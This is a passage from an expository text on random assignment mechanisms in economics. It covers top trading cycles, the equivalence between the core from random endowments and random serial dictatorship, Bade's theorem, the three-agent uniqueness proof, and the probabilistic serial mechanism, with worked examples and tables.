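Top trading cycles is the best-known deterministic mechanism that is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy without being a serial dictatorship. Agents start with one object each and trade, instead of choosing in turn. Handing out the starting objects at random makes the mechanism fair and produces exactly the same lottery as RSD. Between 1996 and 2020, a series of papers extended this result to every deterministic mechanism with those three properties.

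### Top trading cycles

Suppose a market is balanced and each agent owns one object. The mechanism runs in rounds:

1. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite object among those still in the market. If she owns it herself, she points to herself.
2. There are finitely many agents, so following the arrows always leads to at least one cycle. Each agent on a cycle gets the object of the agent she points to.
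3. The agents on cycles leave with their new objects, and the others start again from step 1.

In the example from the first section, agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Suppose agent 1 starts with b, agent 2 with c and agent 3 with a. Agents 1 and 2 both point to agent 3, who points to agent 1. Agents 1 and 3 swap objects and leave, and agent 2 keeps c.

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced this kind of market in 1974 and presented the algorithm, which is due to David Gale. They were looking for assignments in the core, where no group of agents can redistribute its own starting objects so that someone in the group gains and nobody in it loses. As Knuth explains in *An exact analysis of stable allocation* (1996), there is always exactly one such assignment, and Gale's algorithm finds it. Agents on a first-round cycle can get their favourites by trading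 with each other, so every assignment in the core must give them those favourites. Once they have left, the same argument applies to the next round.

The order in which cycles leave does not matter, because the agents on a cycle keep pointing to each other until they trade. We can therefore pick one agent and keep removing cycles that do not include her until none is left. Her report cannot affect which objects remain. The arrows from every remaining agent now lead to her, since they would otherwise lead to a cycle without her. So she completes a cycle and gets whichever remaining object she points to.

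She therefore faces a fixed set of objects and does best by reporting truthfully, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. It is also non-bossy, because if two different reports get her the same object, the same cycle forms under both and the market continues in the same way afterwards. It is efficient because its outcome is the same as that of a serial dictatorship in which agents choose in the order they leave. Agents who leave in the first round get their favourites, those who leave in the second get the best of what remains, and so on.

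### Trading from random endowments

An agent who starts with a popular object has an advantage. The organiser can remove this advantage by assigning the starting objects at random, with all n! assignments equally likely, and then running top trading cycles. This mechanism, called the core from random endowments, is a symmetrisation in which the roles are the starting objects.

Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez (1998), in *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments in House Allocation*, and Knuth independently proved that the core from random endowments gives the same lottery as RSD at every preference profile. This is stronger than welfare equivalence, because each complete assignment has the same probability under both mechanisms. Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, reports that Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez took the result to support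 the wide use of RSD in practice.

Knuth had a different purpose, which was to work out how well traders do on average. If all rankings are equally likely and independent, the ranks that the agents give to the objects they receive add up on average to

$$(n+1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1n\right)-n.$$

With 100 agents, an agent gets about her fourth choice on average. This average is easy to calculate for serial dictatorship, and the equivalence implies that it is the same for trading.

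The equivalence assumes that people report truthfully under both mechanisms. Schmelzer (2018) compared the two experimentally in *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* and found that RSD performed better because participants played their dominant strategy more often. In theory, truth-telling is optimal under both, but this may be easier to see when people choose from a list of available objects than when they trade.

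### Matching deals to orders

There are n! ways to deal out the starting objects and n! orders of choice. The equivalence follows if, at each preference profile, the deals can be matched one to one with the orders so that each deal leads to the same assignment as its matching order. Each assignment then results from as many deals as orders, so it has the same probability under both mechanisms.

Knuth gives an explicit rule for turning an order into a deal and back. *A General Equivalence Theorem for Allocation of Indivisible Objects* (Carroll, 2013) gives a later proof that is easier to follow because it counts the two sides without specifying every match.

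For a given deal, we run top trading cycles and list the agents by the round in which they leave. A serial dictatorship in this order gives the same assignment, regardless of how we order agents who leave in the same round. We still need to order those agents so that, across all deals, every order of choice comes up exactly once.

For this, we must recover the rounds from the order. We read down the list from the top until we reach an agent with the same favourite as someone before her. The agents before her form the first round. We then remove them and their favourites, and read on in the same way to find the second round, and so on. This works if each later round's list begins with an agent who has just lost the object she was pointing to, since her old favourite is then the same as that of someone in the previous round. Such an agent always exists, because a cycle in which nobody had changed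 her target would have traded a round earlier.

Suppose s agents leave together in some later round, and u of them have just lost their targets. There are u(s − 1)! ways to order the s agents with one of these u at the front. We also need to count the ways to deal the group's objects among its members so that nobody leaves earlier, which requires that no cycle consist only of agents who have kept their targets.

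We can count these deals by deciding, for each member, who owns the object she points to. Start with the s − u agents who have kept their targets. For the first of them there are s possible owners, but one choice is forbidden, because she would own the object herself and would already have left. For the second there are s − 1 owners left, and again exactly one would close a forbidden cycle. This continues for all the agents who have kept their targets. The other u agents face no restriction, so the number of deals is

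$$(s-1)(s-2)\cdots u\;\times\;u!\;=\;u\,(s-1)!.$$

The two numbers are equal, so we can match orders and deals within the round in any way. The first round has no earlier targets to lose, and both numbers are s!. Combining the matchings from each round matches all orders to all deals.

In the example with three agents, the match looks like this. Starting objects and assignments are for agents 1, 2 and 3 in turn.

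| Order of choice | Who leaves in each round | Starting objects | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, then 2, then 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2, then 1, then 3 | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | 1 and 3, then 2 | a, c, b or b, c, a | a, c, b |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 3, then 1 | c, a, b or c, b, a | c, a, b |

Agents 1 and 3 have different favourites, so if they come first and second, in either order, they belong to the same round. One must start with a and the other with b. In both cases, agent 1 ends up with a and agent 3 with b.

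The restriction on the front of the list matters at other profiles, such as the one where agent 3's favourite is c instead. If agent 1 leaves alone with a, and agents 2 and 3 leave together in the second round, agent 3 cannot have started with c, or she would have left in the first round. So agent 2 started with c and agent 3 with b. Only the order 1, 2, 3 fits this deal, because only agent 2 has just lost her target.

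### Priority lists and inheritance

Pathak and Sethuraman (2011), in *Lotteries in student assignment*, extended the equivalence to the question of whether New York City should assign high school places with one citywide lottery or a separate lottery at each school. They proved that the choice makes no difference when students have strict preferences and schools are indifferent between students.

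This result uses a more general form of top trading cycles. Each object has a priority list of all the agents, and the agent at the top controls the object. She can take it or trade it, and if she leaves with a different object, control passes to the next agent on the list who is still in the market. With a single lottery all the lists are the same, so one student controls every remaining place at each step and the mechanism is a serial dictatorship. With separate lotteries, different students control different places and can trade them. Trading prevents the outcome that Tasnim objected to in Amsterdam, where two pupils each get the school the other wanted.

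In the original core from random endowments, everyone starts with exactly one object. Under priority lists, one agent may control several objects at the start while others control none. In a 2011 working paper, Lee and Sethuraman extended the result to a family of mechanisms that Szilvia Pápai had introduced in 2000, in which who inherits an object can depend on who has already left and what they took. Their proof, by induction, expresses the outcomes of two mechanisms in terms of smaller markets and shows that the differences cancel.

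Carroll's theorem circulated before Lee and Sethuraman's paper and covers fewer mechanisms, because each object's priority list is fixed in advance. Its main contribution is to describe the lists in terms of abstract roles, so that a single counting argument covers all of them. In one of Carroll's examples with three agents, one role initially controls two objects and another controls none. Assigning the roles at random produces three assignments, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. RSD produces the same assignments with the same probabilities.

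Carroll also considered random draws that treat agents alike only within certain groups. Such draws are useful in housing, for example, where some applicants already have a home they are entitled to keep. These draws produce a hybrid of serial dictatorship and trading instead of RSD. Each group has its own random order, and only the first remaining member of each group can control objects.

### Bade's theorem for all non-bossy mechanisms

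*Random Serial Dictatorship* (Bade 2018; journal version 2020) completed the series by showing that symmetrising any efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy deterministic mechanism gives RSD. The theorem holds for any numbers of agents and objects, provided agents prefer every object to receiving nothing.

The proof starts by describing all such mechanisms. They work like top trading cycles with inheritance, with two additions. The first is brokerage, a weaker form of control than ownership. A broker cannot simply take the object she controls, and instead points to her favourite among the objects that other agents own. The second is what Bade calls a braid, a procedure that can allocate the last three objects. It avoids one particular assignment of these objects as far as efficiency allows. Pycia and Ünver had developed the idea of brokerage, and they extended their description to cover braids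 after Bade's work.

Bade then turns any mechanism of this kind into a serial dictatorship through a series of small changes, none of which affects the symmetrised lottery. The main change merges the property of two owners. Suppose role 1 owns a, role 2 owns b and role 3 owns c in mechanism M<sub>0</sub>. In M<sub>1</sub>, role 1 owns both a and b, and when she leaves, role 2 inherits whichever of the two remains.

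Suppose each agent plays the role with her own number, agents 1 and 2 rank c first, and agent 3 ranks b first. In M<sub>0</sub>, agents 2 and 3 swap their objects and agent 1 keeps a. In M<sub>1</sub>, agent 1 owns b, so she swaps it for agent 3's c, and agent 2 is left with a. But if agents 1 and 2 exchange roles in M<sub>1</sub>, agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets c and agent 3 gets b, as in M<sub>0</sub> with the original roles.

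This is true in general. Whenever M<sub>0</sub> and M<sub>1</sub> disagree, exchanging the first two roles in M<sub>1</sub> restores the outcome of M<sub>0</sub>. Every assignment therefore results from the same number of role draws in both mechanisms, so their symmetrisations are the same. If the agent in role 1 then also takes over c, she owns everything and chooses first. Repeating the procedure for the remaining agents produces a mechanism in which they choose one at a time, though the order may still depend on what earlier agents took. A final series of role exchanges makes the order fixed.

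Braids have no owners to merge, so they need a different argument. With three agents and three objects, the symmetrisation of a braid satisfies the three axioms. Bogomolnaia and Moulin had already proved that only RSD satisfies them in a market of this size, so the symmetrised braid must be RSD. If there are more than three agents, the draw of roles first decides which three take part in the braid.

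The whole proof relies on a description that requires non-bossiness. In all of these mechanisms, control over the remaining objects depends only on which agents have left and what they took. In a bossy mechanism, it can also depend on how those agents ranked objects they did not receive, so the description no longer applies.

Some bossy mechanisms still become RSD when roles are drawn at random. In the bossy example from the first section, the first agent's report also determines who goes next. If we draw the roles at random, each agent is equally likely to choose first. Whatever she reports, the other two are equally likely to choose second, because each is equally likely to hold either of the remaining roles, so the result is RSD. Bade asked whether all efficient and strategy-proof deterministic mechanisms become RSD in this way, but could not extend the proof without a trading procedure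 that describes them all.

Basteck later derived the equivalences from Knuth's to Bade's as a corollary of his own characterisation of RSD.

### Why these theorems do not prove uniqueness

Bade's theorem would settle the uniqueness question for anonymous mechanisms if all of them were lotteries over the deterministic mechanisms it covers. Suppose an anonymous mechanism f uses deterministic mechanisms M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on with fixed probabilities λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on, and each of them is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy. Symmetrising f leaves it unchanged, because it is already anonymous. But it also turns each M<sub>k</sub> into RSD, so

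$$f=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathrm{RSD}=\mathrm{RSD}.$$

If f satisfies only equal treatment of equals, symmetrising it might change it, and the argument shows only that the symmetrised version is RSD.

The larger problem is that f need not be a lottery of this kind. For a market of fixed size, the conditions for strategy-proofness are linear equations and inequalities in the probabilities. The strategy-proof mechanisms therefore form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and each mechanism is a weighted average of the polytope's corners. Studying deterministic mechanisms would be enough if every corner were deterministic, but Pycia and Ünver showed in 2015 that some are not. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, write that the tools in that work came from a failed attempt to prove the RSD conjecture.

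This can happen with three agents and three objects. A coin toss decides whether agent 1 gets her favourite object or her second choice. Agent 2 then takes whichever of the other two objects she prefers, and agent 3 gets the last one. Nobody can gain by lying, because agent 1 already has the best chances the coin allows, agent 2 cannot influence which two objects she chooses from, and agent 3's report has no effect.

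Yet no lottery over deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms gives agent 1 these probabilities. When the reports of agents 2 and 3 are fixed, a deterministic strategy-proof mechanism gives agent 1 her favourite object from a set that does not depend on her own report. Agent 1 never gets her last choice under the coin toss, so the lottery can use only mechanisms that offer her at least two objects. A set of two objects includes her favourite under four of her six possible rankings, and a set of three always does. Averaged over the six rankings, she would therefore get her favourite with probability at least 2/3 under any such lottery, but she gets it with probability 1/2 under the coin toss.

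This mechanism is not always efficient. If agent 1 gets her second choice and agent 2 takes agent 1's favourite, both may want to swap. But requiring efficiency does not solve the problem, as the result by Brandt and colleagues in the previous section shows. Even if a mechanism is a lottery over efficient and strategy-proof deterministic mechanisms, some of those may be bossy, and Bade's theorem does not cover bossy mechanisms.

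To get around both obstacles, Bade suggested working directly with the three axioms, as Bogomolnaia and Moulin had done. This approach cannot work for markets of every size, given the rival mechanisms that Basteck and Ehlers present in *On constrained efficiency of strategy proof random assignment* (2025).

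## The 2001 theorem for three agents, and why no axiom can be dropped

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proved that with three agents and three objects, RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies the three axioms. The theorem does not assume anonymity, neutrality or non-bossiness. Nor does it assume that the mechanism is a lottery over deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms, so it avoids both obstacles that kept Bade's theorem from establishing uniqueness.

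Pycia and Troyan point out that uniqueness is almost immediate with two agents and two objects. It follows from efficiency and equal treatment, without strategy-proofness. If the agents have different favourites, efficiency gives each agent her favourite. If they have the same ranking, equal treatment gives each agent a probability of 1/2 of receiving each object.

With three agents, strategy-proofness is needed. Suppose agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. No two rankings are the same, so equal treatment imposes no constraint. Efficiency allows any lottery over the assignments (a, c, b), (b, a, c) and (c, a, b), where each triple lists the objects that agents 1, 2 and 3 get, in that order. The weights can be fixed only by comparing this profile with others, as strategy-proofness does.

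### The proof by adjacent swaps

The clearest proof is by Ben Zaquen and Holzman, and it also works with more than three objects. They suppose that a mechanism f satisfies the axioms but differs from RSD at some profile. By swapping adjacent objects in the agents' rankings, they show that f must also differ from RSD at a profile where all three agents have the same favourite, but the axioms rule out any difference there. With exactly three objects, we can work through the argument in numbers.

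Strategy-proofness ensures that when an agent swaps two adjacent objects in its ranking, only its probabilities of receiving those two objects can change. Efficiency forces certain entries of the matrix to be zero and makes every row and column sum to 1.

In 48 of the 216 profiles, the three agents have different favourites. The only efficient assignment then gives each agent her favourite, so f agrees with RSD. In 24 of the remaining profiles all three agents share a favourite, and in the other 144 exactly two do.

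**All three agents share a favourite.** Call it a. If the agents also agree on the other two objects, their rankings are identical, and equal treatment gives each agent each object with probability 1/3. Otherwise one agent disagrees with the other two. Say agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks a, c, b. The axioms fix the matrix one object at a time:

- *Object a.* If agent 3 swapped c and b, all three rankings would be identical and her chance of a would be 1/3. By strategy-proofness the swap does not affect this chance, so it is 1/3 already. By equal treatment, agents 1 and 2 split the remaining 2/3 and also get 1/3 each.
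- *Object b.* Agent 3 never gets b. If she did, agent 1 or agent 2 would have c, and the two of them would want to swap, which efficiency excludes. So agents 1 and 2 share b, and equal treatment gives each of them 1/2.
- *Object c.* The rows must sum to 1, so agents 1 and 2 get c with probability 1/6 each and agent 3 gets it with probability 2/3.

RSD also satisfies the axioms, so it must have the same matrix. Hence f equals RSD when all three agents share a favourite.

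**Two agents share a favourite.** Say agents 1 and 2 rank a first and agent 3 ranks b first. Agent 3 never gets a, because agent 1 or 2 would then have b, and that agent and agent 3 would both want to swap.

Now let agent 3 move a up her ranking, one place at a time, until it is at the top. If she ranks b, c, a, her first swap exchanges c and a. This swap cannot affect her chance of b, and her chance of a is zero before and after, so her chance of c does not change either. Her last swap exchanges b and a. Her chance of a rises from zero to 1/3, the value we just found for a favourite shared by all three agents. Her chance of c does not change, so her chance of b falls by 1/3.

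These changes are the same under f as under RSD, so any difference between agent 3's lotteries under f and RSD at the first profile would be the same at the last one. But all three agents share a favourite at the last profile, so no difference is possible there. Agent 3's lottery at the first profile is therefore the same under f as under RSD.

That leaves agents 1 and 2. If they have the same ranking, equal treatment splits whatever agent 3 leaves equally between them, and f agrees with RSD. If not, suppose agent 1 ranks a, b, c and agent 2 ranks a, c, b. If agent 2 swapped b and c, the rankings would match, and each agent would get a with probability 1/2, since agent 3 never gets it. Strategy-proofness implies that this swap cannot change agent 2's chance of getting a, so that chance is also 1/2 under the original rankings, and agent 1 gets a with the remaining probability of 1/2.

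Agent 2 cannot get b, because agent 3, who never gets a, would then have c, and they would both want to swap. So agent 2 gets c with probability 1/2. Since the columns must sum to 1, the lotteries of agents 2 and 3 determine agent 1's. This covers every profile and completes the proof.

There are only six cases, up to renaming the agents and objects. Each lottery below lists the chances of a, b and c in that order.

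| Rankings of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Number of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All a, b, c | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6 |
| a, b, c; a, b, c; a, c, b | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 18 |
| a, b, c; a, b, c; b first | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 36 |
| a, c, b; a, c, b; b first | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 36 |
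| a, b, c; a, c, b; b first | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 5/6, 1/6 | 72 |
| a first; b first; c first | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 48 |

The fifth case is the only one that efficiency and equal treatment do not settle. Together with strategy-proofness, they give its three efficient assignments probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

At two points in the proof, agents had the same chance of a although they disagreed about b and c. Ben Zaquen and Holzman generalise this in a lemma they call Equal Treatment for All. It concerns an object that every efficient assignment gives to somebody, and the agents who get it in at least one such assignment. If these agents all rank the same set of objects above it, they all have the same chance of receiving it. The idea is that one of these agents can change her ranking to match another agent's without moving the object past any other object, so her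 chance of it does not change. Once the rankings are the same, equal treatment applies.

### How far the axioms can be weakened

The proof uses only the equations in the swap conditions for strategy-proofness (upper and lower invariance), not the inequality. With three agents, any efficient mechanism that treats equals equally and satisfies these equations must be RSD, so it also satisfies the inequality.

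Equal treatment can also be weaker. Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, replaced it with the requirement that, when two agents have the same ranking, neither has a lottery that strictly dominates the other's. Taken alone, this allows unequal lotteries. Suppose all three agents rank a, b, c, and consider this matrix from Nesterov's paper:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
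| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Agent 1 has the best chance of a and agent 3 has the best chance of avoiding c, so no lottery dominates another. Nesterov argues that domination is the more serious kind of unfairness because an agent could prove it from the submitted rankings and the lotteries alone. A complaint about the matrix above would depend on utilities that only the agent knows.

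With three agents, RSD is still the only rule that satisfies the weaker requirement and the other axioms. Nesterov's proof also works through six types of profile. Whenever it compares two agents with the same ranking, the other axioms already imply that they have equal chances of one of the three objects. Their lotteries can then differ only in how they divide the remaining probability between the other two objects. If they did differ, the lottery with more probability on the better of those two would dominate the other. The weaker requirement rules this out, so the lotteries must be equal.

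### Mechanisms that satisfy only two of the axioms

Some of the axioms can be weakened, but none can be dropped, because for each one there is a mechanism that violates it and satisfies the other two.

| Mechanism | Ex post efficiency | Equal treatment of equals | Strategy-proofness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship in a fixed order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every object with probability 1/3 | No | Yes | Yes |
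| Probabilistic serial mechanism | Yes | Yes | No |

A serial dictatorship in the order 1, 2, 3 fails equal treatment because agent 1 always gets a and agent 3 always gets c when all three agents rank the objects a, b, c.

Drawing the order at random does not automatically solve this. Suppose an organiser uses the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 with probability 1/3 each. Every agent is equally likely to choose first, second or third, and efficiency and strategy-proofness still hold because the draw does not depend on the reports. Yet if agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c and agent 3 ranks b, a, c, agent 1 gets a with probability 2/3 and agent 2 gets it with probability only 1/3. At this profile, a goes to whichever of agents 1 and 2 chooses earlier, and agent 1 comes before agent 2 in two of the three orders.

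The simplest mechanism that gives up efficiency assigns every agent each object with probability 1/3, whatever the agents report. So nobody can gain by lying, and everyone has the same lottery. But if the three agents have different favourites, each gets her favourite only a third of the time, although all of them could have theirs for certain.

*Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment* gives a less wasteful example, a mechanism that draws one agent at random to take her favourite object and then distributes the rest uniformly at random among the others. It is strategy-proof because an agent's report matters only if she is drawn, and in that case reporting truthfully gets her favourite object. When agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c and agent 3 ranks b, a, c, it gives the same matrix as RSD. With three different favourites, however, each agent gets hers with probability 2/3 instead of 1,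 because the two agents who were not drawn may receive each other's favourites and cannot swap.

### The probabilistic serial mechanism

Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced the probabilistic serial mechanism in the same paper as the theorem. It treats each object as one unit of probability that agents can divide, and it is usually described as simultaneous eating:

1. Every agent starts eating her favourite object, and all agents eat at the same speed of one unit per unit of time.
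2. When an object runs out, the agents who were eating it each move on to their favourite among those that are left.
3. At time 1 every object is gone. The share of an object that an agent has eaten is her probability of receiving it.

By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, some lottery over whole assignments produces these probabilities.

Two agents with the same ranking eat the same objects at the same times, so the mechanism treats equals equally. It is also ex post efficient. Suppose some assignment in the lottery were inefficient. Then some agents could trade in a circle, each getting an object she prefers to her own. Each of them ate some of her own object, which she would have started only after the better one ran out. So the object she wants ran out before the one she has. Applying this around the whole circle implies that an object ran out before itself, which is impossible.

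The mechanism is not strategy-proof. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. If everyone reports truthfully, the eating goes as follows:

- Until time 1/2, agents 1 and 2 eat a while agent 3 eats b. Object a is then gone, and half of b is left.
- From 1/2 to 2/3, all three eat b and get another 1/6 each.
- From 2/3 to 1, all three eat c and get 1/3 each.

Agent 1 ends up with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 for a, b and c. Now suppose she reports b, a, c instead:

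- Until time 1/2, agents 1 and 3 eat b while agent 2 eats a. Object b is then gone, and half of a is left.
- From 1/2 to 3/4, agents 1 and 2 share the rest of a and get 1/4 each. Agent 3 prefers c to a, so she eats 1/4 of c.
- From 3/4 to 1, all three eat the rest of c and get 1/4 each.

Agent 1's probabilities of getting a, b and c are now 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Lying raises her chance of getting one of her two best objects from 2/3 to 3/4, because she eats b from the start and a lasts longer with only agent 2 eating it.

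Whether this is worth it depends on how much she likes b. Let her utilities be 1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0 for c. RSD gives her the same lottery as the probabilistic serial mechanism if she tells the truth, but a different one if she lies:

| Mechanism and report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic serial, truth | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.65 |
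| Probabilistic serial, lie | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.70 |
| RSD, truth | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.65 |
| RSD, lie | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.62 |

Under both mechanisms, the lie raises her chance of b and lowers her chance of a. Under RSD, her chance of c stays at 1/3, as the swap conditions require, so she only exchanges some chance of a better object for an equal chance of a worse one. Under the probabilistic serial mechanism, her chance of c falls to 1/4, which violates lower invariance because she has only swapped the two objects above c. The mechanism does satisfy upper invariance, because an agent has already eaten her shares of any higher-ranked objects by the time she reaches the swapped pair.

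If b is worth u to agent 1, her expected utility is 1/2 + u/6 when she reports truthfully and 1/4 + u/2 when she lies, so she gains by lying only if u is greater than 3/4. Neither lottery dominates the other, since she has a better chance of getting a when she reports truthfully. The mechanism can therefore still satisfy the weaker condition on incentives from the first section.

The lie also requires agent 1 to know something about agent 3's ranking. If agent 3 ranked b, a, c, both agents would move on to a after finishing b, and lying would give agent 1 a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Her expected utility would then fall to 0.62 instead of rising to 0.70.

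The temptation to misreport can be stronger in larger markets. Chen and de Raaij (2026), in *Random Assignment*, give an example with four agents in which agent 1's second choice is the favourite of two others. If she tells the truth, that object is gone before she gets to it, and she receives one of her two best objects with probability 1/2. If she ranks it first, this probability rises to 2/3, though her probability of receiving her true favourite falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

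When people report truthfully, the two mechanisms can give very similar results. Chen and de Raaij describe a 2006 comparison in which Parag Pathak and coauthors ran both on the truthful rankings of 8,255 New York City students. Almost the same numbers of students got their first choice, their second choice and so on under both. If the results are that close, giving up strategy-proofness gains little. RSD also spares families from working out what others will report, which may be harder for those from less privileged backgrounds.

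### From three agents to any number

The theorem left open whether RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies the three axioms for every number of agents. The original proof could not settle this because, as Pycia and Troyan note, Bogomolnaia and Moulin relied on ordinal efficiency, which is incompatible with equal treatment and strategy-proofness in balanced markets with four or more agents.

The proof by adjacent swaps does not extend easily either. With three objects, two known probabilities determine an agent's whole lottery, and two can always be derived. With four objects, two probabilities still leave open how the rest is divided between the other two objects. There are also far more profiles in which equal treatment does not apply because all the rankings differ. In 2023, Brandt and colleagues still described the general case as a long-standing open problem.

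## 1990 to 2026: what happens when one axiom is made stronger

Each of the three axioms has a natural stronger version. The stronger versions require that agents have no reason to trade chances before the draw, that no agent prefers another's lottery, and that no group can gain by lying together. Theorems proved between 1990 and 2016 showed that no mechanism can satisfy any one of these conditions together with the other two original axioms. Later work measured how far RSD falls short of them and examined whether the shortfall matters in large markets.

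### Ex ante efficiency

RSD uses only rankings, so it cannot take account of how strongly agents feel. Suppose three agents all rank the objects a, b, c. Agent 1 has utilities 1, 0.1 and 0, and agent 2 has utilities 1, 0.9 and 0. RSD gives everyone each object with probability 1/3. Agent 1 would happily give agent 2 her whole chance of b in return for half of agent 2's chances of a and c:

| | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Expected utility under RSD | Expected utility after the trade |
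|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

An assignment matrix is ex ante efficient if no other matrix gives every agent at least as much expected utility and some agent more. This is stronger than ordinal efficiency, and agents must report their utilities for a mechanism to achieve it. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a mechanism that gives all agents the same budget of artificial money and lets them buy chances of receiving objects at market-clearing prices. Nesterov notes that its outcomes are efficient and envy-free, but that it is not strategy-proof.

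Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that with three or more agents, no mechanism satisfies all three of ex ante efficiency, strategy-proofness and equal treatment. Equal treatment here means that agents who report the same utilities get the same lottery.

A short argument for three agents shows where the conflict comes from. Every agent has utility 1 for a and 0 for c. The utility of b is w for agent 1, v for agent 2 and u for agent 3, where 1/2 > w > v > u > 0. Efficiency requires shifting b towards the agents who value it most, in exchange for a mixture of a and c. Together with strategy-proofness, this implies that agent 3 never gets b and agent 1 never gets c.

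Agent 3's lottery therefore involves only a and c. Whatever her utility for b, she wants as much chance of a as possible, so her lottery cannot depend on the exact utility she reports for b as long as that utility remains the lowest. Similarly, agent 1's lottery involves only a and b, and it cannot depend on the exact utility she reports for b as long as that utility remains the highest.

If all three agents instead report v, equal treatment gives each a lottery worth (1 + v)/3. An agent's expected utility cannot jump as her own report changes, or she would gain by lying near the jump. If one agent changes her report from v, her new lottery must therefore still be worth (1 + v)/3 to someone who values b at v. The three objects together are worth 1 + v to such a person, so the two agents who still report v also get (1 + v)/3 each. Changing a second agent's report in the same way shows that,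 at the original profile, agent 2 values all three lotteries at (1 + v)/3.

So agent 2's expected utility is (1 + v)/3 for every v between u and w. Strategy-proofness requires this utility to rise with v at a rate equal to her probability of getting b, so that probability is 1/3. Agent 3 has no chance of b, so agent 1 gets b with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3. But agent 2 values agent 1's lottery at (1 + 2v)/3, which is more than the (1 + v)/3 she gets from her own. The axioms therefore contradict each other.

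### Ordinal efficiency and the four-agent example

Ordinal efficiency asks for less, because it rules out only trades that every agent would accept whatever her utilities. RSD satisfies it with three agents but not with four. In an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. In any order, the first two agents take a and b, and the last two take c and d. Agent 1 gets b only if agent 2 chooses first and she chooses second, which has probability 1/12. She gets d only if agent 2 chooses third and she chooses last, which also has probability 1/12. The other agents are in the same position:

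| | Best object | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Better for everyone | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The organiser can achieve the second row by tossing one coin to divide a and c between agents 1 and 2, and another to divide b and d between agents 3 and 4.

After the draw, no trade would benefit everyone involved. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, agent 2 gets b, and the agents who would like b have only c and d to offer. If the order is 3, 4, 1, 2, agent 4 gets a. Before the draw, agents 2 and 4 would both gain by exchanging agent 2's chance of b for agent 4's chance of a, but no single order gives b to agent 2 and a to agent 4.

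Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a simple test for such trades. Draw an arrow from object x to object y if some agent prefers x to y but has a positive chance of y. A matrix is ordinally efficient if and only if the arrows form no cycle. In the example, agent 1 creates an arrow from a to b, and agent 3 creates one from b to a. Manea adds that if RSD is ordinally efficient at some profile, so is every ex post efficient matrix at that profile. This is because RSD gives every efficient assignment a positive probability, so its arrows include those of every ex post efficient matrix.

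Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no mechanism is ordinally efficient and strategy-proof while also treating equals equally. We can check this for four agents by adding up the chances of getting a single object.

Suppose a mechanism has all three properties, and first consider profiles where everyone ranks either a, b, c, d or b, a, c, d. Each agent then gets c with probability 1/4 and d with probability 1/4. When all the rankings are the same, this follows from equal treatment. An agent who swaps a and b does not change her own chances of c and d, and equal treatment extends the result to the others. Each agent therefore gets a or b with probability 1/2. If two agents rank a first and two rank b first, ordinal efficiency implies that each gets her favourite with probability 1/2 and never gets her second choice.

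Now let agent 4 rank the objects a, c, b, d. She never gets b, because whoever had c would want to swap with her. Her chance of c is therefore the sum of the chances of b and c that she would have if she ranked a, b, c, d. The other agents still rank either a, b, c, d or b, a, c, d. The table shows everyone's chance of c, depending on how many of agents 1, 2 and 3 rank b first:

| Number who rank b first | Agent 4 | Each of those who rank b first | Each of the others who rank a first |
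|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | – | 1/6 |
| 1 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/24 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5/24 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | – |

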